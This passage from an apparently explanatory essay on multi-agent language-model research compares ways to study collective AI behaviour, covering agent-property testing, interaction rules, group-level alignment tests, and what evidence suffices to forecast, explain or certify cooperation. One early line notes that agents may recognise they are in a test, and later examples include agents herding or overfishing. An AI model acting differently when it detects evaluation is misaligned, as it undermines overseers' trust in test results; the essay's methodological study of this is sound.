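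If the agents changed letters, recall would be a less likely explanation of the original result, but the agents might still rely on recall in the familiar version. Ruling that out would require a model trained without any text about coordination games.

### What should researchers study?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues for testing properties of single agents instead of running more Prisoner's Dilemmas with language models. Current agents respond heavily to wording, may recognise that they are in a test, and may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing their own goals. The Foundation proposes measuring properties such as altruism, trustworthiness and willingness to punish rule-breakers, and separately studying how each affects groups. The best argument for this is that researchers can test one property in many unrelated tasks, which makes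 it easier to separate from the effects of wording and reasoning ability.

Finding out how a property of an agent affects groups requires experiments on groups, which are hard to interpret. The Foundation gives the example of the universalization result in GovSim. Silverio and colleagues attributed most of that result to a number in the prompt. The Foundation also acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another.

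In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) focus on local interactions, in which one agent's output becomes another's input. They want researchers to state the rules of interaction exactly, check whether these rules generate a harmful outcome, and then vary them. The approach is attractive mainly because designers choose who sees what, who moves first and how much agents remember, so they can fix a problem caused by one of these choices without retraining the model.

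Pierucci and colleagues' own example shows how easily individual behaviour can be mistaken for interaction. Their agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and endorsed almost exclusively those near the top, while visible endorsements from other agents had a smaller effect. They present the preference for top items as a cause of herding. But an agent reading a list alone could have the same preference, and because the program reshuffled the feed each time, that preference wouldn't by itself make agents choose the same items. It would do so on a platform that shows everyone the same ranking, which is the danger they warn about.

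*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that behaviour depends jointly on the agent and its social setting. It draws on a long debate in psychology about whether character or circumstances better explain what people do. A joint explanation is plausible for language models because they start with extensive social knowledge from training and then adapt to the prompt. The earlier pairings of large and small Llama models fit this view, because the effect of replacing one model depended on its partner.

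Almost any result is compatible with the claim that both the agent and the setting matter. A useful theory has to specify which combinations of the two behave differently, and researchers can't test them all. Ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a model can appear more than once, and that is before varying the prompt or the game.

The remaining option is to experiment on whole societies. Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment at the group level, and in the follow-up study, Flint and colleagues add that tests at one group size can miss risks that appear at another. The reversals in the naming game strongly support this. However, each run of a whole society gives only one independent result and doesn't show why it occurred. Flint and colleagues also simulated their largest groups without live language models, which they could do only because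 they had first measured a single agent's decision rule.

These approaches are more compatible than they sound, and the naming-game studies combine several of them. The kind of evidence someone needs depends on how they want to use the result.

### When aggregate evidence is enough

Suppose a third of the agents on a large platform cooperate in each round, and two decision rules fit this rate equally well. Under the responsive rule, each agent cooperates with probability

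0.2 + 0.4 × (share of agents that cooperated last round)

Under the fixed rule, each agent cooperates with probability 1/3 whatever the others do. The table gives the long-run cooperation rate under each rule.

| Situation | Responsive rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 33% | 33% |
| Agents that always cooperate replace 30% of the population | 61% | 53% |
| One agent moves to a population where 5% cooperate (that agent's own rate) | 22% | 33% |

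Forecasting under unchanged conditions requires only aggregate evidence. An operator who wants to forecast next month's cooperation rate doesn't need to know which rule the agents follow, but does need to check the forecast on new runs and report the spread of outcomes as well as the average. If 26 of 40 groups settle on one convention and 14 on another, an average describes none of them. The conditions must also be the same in every respect that matters, including the number of agents. A forecast based on 24 agents may fail for 10,000 even if the model and prompt are identical.

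An operator can also use aggregate evidence to **forecast the effect of a change**, if they can test that exact change. For example, they could add steady cooperators to a random half of 40 test populations and compare cooperation rates between the two halves. The result would include any spillover effects, and the operator wouldn't need to know the agents' decision rule.

If the operator can't run such a test, or can run it only in much smaller populations, they have to base the forecast on the agents' decision rules and interactions. If cooperation has always stayed near 33%, past records don't show how agents behave when 61% of the others cooperate. The operator would have to question agents about invented histories, derive a decision rule from their answers, and simulate the population with that rule.

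**Explaining the outcome** requires evidence that the proposed process occurs and affects the outcome. Pierucci and colleagues say an explanation must generate the phenomenon, identify the process that produces it, and be supported by real cases. Both rules generate a cooperation rate of 33%, so matching that rate meets only the first requirement.

To test whether agents cooperate partly because others do, a researcher could show every agent a record in which nobody cooperated. Cooperation should fall to 20% under the responsive rule and stay at 33% under the fixed one. A fall to 20% would mean responding to others accounts for about 13 of the 33 percentage points of cooperation. It would not show why agents respond to others, or whether agents outside the simulation do the same.

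Certifying an agent for use elsewhere requires the most evidence. If a responsive agent moves to a population where few others cooperate, a certificate based on the 33% rate would be wrong. The certifier therefore needs to know how the agent responds to partners it hasn't met, including persistent defectors and partners that resume cooperating after defecting. Test conditions should also resemble ordinary use.

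Testing a single agent isn't enough to certify it, because a company may release thousands of copies. The certifier should also test groups of copies at several sizes, and groups that mix the agent with others it is likely to meet. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts simulations as a way to check predictions based on agents' properties, and such predictions would also help a certifier decide which of the many possible groups to run. For example, if an agent stops limiting its catch as soon as someone else overfishes, the certifier should run it with one partner that overfishes as well as with copies of itself. The certificate could then state which partners, group sizes and model version it covers.
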